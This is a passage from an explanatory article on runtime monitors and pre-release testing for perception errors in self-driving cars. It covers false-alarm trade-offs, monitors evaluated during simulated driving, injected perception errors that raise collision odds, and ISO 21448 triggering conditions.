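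When TRIM is set to catch 80% of the frames with misses, it also raises an alarm in 50% of the frames without them. By Bayes' rule, an alarm then raises the chance of a miss only from 15% to about 22%. When TRIM is set to catch 95%, it raises a false alarm in 76% of the frames without misses, so a car that slowed at every alarm would slow most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a supervisory signal that takes little compute, and don't suggest that it could guarantee safety alone.

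Monitors for camera detectors work better in easy conditions. The monitor in *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines signals from several layers of the detector. It scored 0.91 for one detector on KITTI, a set of urban driving images, but between 0.72 and 0.80 on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light. Some of the alarms counted as false were probably correct, because the images contained unlabelled distant cars.

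Other sensors can also reveal a miss. Lidar points where the camera reports empty road show that the camera may have missed an object, and where, unless thick fog hides the object from both sensors. An image-quality monitor partly covers that case by estimating how well the camera can see, for example from the picture's contrast or the share of pixels at their maximum reading. The monitor can't detect a hidden car, but it can lower the detection rate that the software assumes. But low contrast can also come from a grey wall, and Tesla's degradation detection allegedly missed common conditions that impair the camera's view.

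*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes software that tests how the planner would react if an object were in a given place, and uses the result to decide where to run the detector. It can choose a place even with no sign of an object there, as long as an object there would change what the planner does. In 155 simulated routes that required braking, this method produced the fewest needless hard stops and the fewest missed ones of any arrangement tested.

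The table shows what each method can catch.

| Method | Doubtful input | Confident error | Missed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Yes | No | No |
| Ensemble | Yes | If the networks disagree | If at least one network detects it |
| Unfamiliar-input detection | Only if unfamiliar | If the input looks unusual | If the object looks unusual |
| Conformal prediction | Yes, as a wider range | On average, in calibrated conditions | On average, if it sets the detection threshold |
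| Tracking test | No | If the object departs from its forecast | Only if the object already had a track |
| Monitor of the detector's layers | No | Sometimes | Yes, with many false alarms |
| Disagreement between sensors | Yes | If another sensor is right | If another sensor detects it |
| Image-quality monitor | For the view as a whole | If a poor view caused it | As a warning without a location |

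### Monitors tested while driving

A monitor can score well on recorded frames and still fail to help a car. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors on the same end-to-end planner, using 160 routes from Fail2Drive, a set of simulated drives with rare events. One monitor slowed the car when the planner's scores for its candidate paths were too close together. With this monitor, the car completed 46% of routes successfully, down from 64% without it. The driving score, which gives partial credit, hardly changed (67.6 with the monitor and 66.7 without). On the less familiar half of the routes, the success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

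The two recorded encounters show why uncertainty about the plan was a poor signal. In one, animals crossed the road and the monitor never triggered. In the other, a pedestrian stood in the lane. The monitor issued a warning, but it did not last for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger braking, and the car hit the pedestrian. The three-update rule is meant to suppress false alarms, as was the one-second delay that Uber built into its car.

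The paper's system checks the scene separately by comparing camera with lidar and using a vision-language model to judge doubtful objects. It also tests each planned path against fixed rules and searches for another manoeuvre when no path passes. It completed 84% of the routes. In a separate test on the full benchmark, adding the rules alone cut collisions from 0.45 to 0.10 per route, but success fell slightly because the car often stopped and did not move again. Adding the scene checks halved the remaining collisions and raised success to 74%. Adding the search raised success to 83%, but collisions rose to 0.15. With a perfect list of objects from the simulator, success reached 90%, so perception errors that the checks missed still lowered success by about seven points. These are early results, because the team adapted the rival monitors itself and the search takes seconds per decision.

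*SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a monitor on the planner's internal data to warn of failures such as collisions and missed red lights up to two seconds ahead. On the Bench2Drive routes, at a setting that raised false alarms in 5% of frames, it warned before 50% to 73% of failures, depending on the planner. These warnings came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average. A car at 14 metres a second covers about 20 metres in 1.4 seconds and can stop in 14 metres, so such a warning would be useful in a city. But the team chose that setting using the test routes. With settings fixed beforehand, a simpler monitor that checks whether successive plans agree beat SRP on one of the three planners. A 5% false alarm rate also means three minutes of false alarms in every hour of driving.

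A driving system can read a scene correctly and still respond wrongly. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests driving models that can also reason in words, using pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether an obstacle is present. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of scenes at familiar sites and 65% at new ones. The models did worse when they could replan as they approached. Developers therefore have to test both whether the software registers doubt and whether that doubt changes how the car brakes.

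### Which perception errors lead to crashes

A monitor that can raise only a limited number of false alarms should focus on the errors that do the most harm. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues measure that harm by corrupting the data that the perception software passes to the controller. They call any such error a "hallucination", including a missed object. In their simulation, a car had to find a gap and cross a one-way street on which five other cars had right of way. They ran 18,356 crossings, 9,661 of them with an injected error. Without an injected error, the odds of a collision were about 1 in 100.

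| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| One car missing from the data | 5.2 times |
| A hidden strip of the view | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated, as by a misaligned camera | 2.5 times |
| A car that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| Data 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.8 times |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

Missing information was the most dangerous kind of error, which is a problem for monitors that rely on confidence. False objects also caused crashes, because the controller timed its crossing around cars that weren't there. Errors that lasted for the whole run multiplied the odds of a crash by 3.9 and intermittent ones by 2.3, so a monitor that needs a few updates to react could still prevent some of the harm. A delay of about 0.3 seconds made no clear difference, but a delay of 0.6 seconds tripled the odds.

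But the order of the table depends on the scene. Rotating positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no measurable effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. Removing or inventing the third car in the row even lowered the odds. The controller was also simple and didn't slow down when the data became implausible. On a freeway, where the main danger is a needless stop in front of fast traffic, false objects could rank higher. Developers would have to repeat the experiment with their own planner and in many kinds of scene, which the framework allows because it doesn't depend on a particular sensor or network.

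### Finding triggering conditions before release

Safety standards don't rely only on monitors that run while the car is driving. ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken. It calls for makers to look for triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances in a scene that set off a hazardous reaction. These could include a low sun behind a white trailer, a pickup towed tail-first, or a bus whose rear section hides its front.

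The standard sorts scenes by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Makers start from known weaknesses, such as those of cameras in glare or radar near bridges, and combine them with road layouts, weather and the behaviour of other people. They test the combinations in simulation, on tracks and on roads. When they find a hazardous combination, they can change the software, add a sensor or bar the system from driving in those conditions. They also have to search for hazardous scenes that nobody has thought of, and keep searching after release.

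Tests with known obstacles can find errors that the car cannot detect while driving. A monitor compares signals inside the car, but a tester who has placed a dummy in the fog knows that it is there, and can measure how often the detector misses it and how often the monitor gives no warning. If tests show that the detector finds only 20% of stopped cars at a visibility of 100 metres, engineers can program a lower speed for that visibility, which applies even when the monitor gives no warning.

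Error injection helps direct the search because it starts from the effect. If removing one car from the data for a second leads to a crash at a certain kind of junction, testers can look for the glare, parked van or dark paint that would make the system miss a car there. Nascimento and colleagues point out that developers can study an error this way before they understand its cause.

*Connected Dependability Cage* describes two monitors, one that detects disagreement between perception models and one that detects unfamiliar scenes. Both save the moments that trigger them so that engineers can improve the models. The developers have tested the monitors only qualitatively and one at a time. Rules increasingly call for monitoring as well as testing. According to Keser and Knoll, both the EU's AI Act and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, call for monitoring while the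 system runs.

No search can show that the list of triggering conditions is complete. Three million miles without a new one would show only that new ones probably occur less than once in a million miles on the same roads, in the same weather and with the same software. A software update can create a new condition, as Cruise's did before the bus crash, and the count then has to start again.
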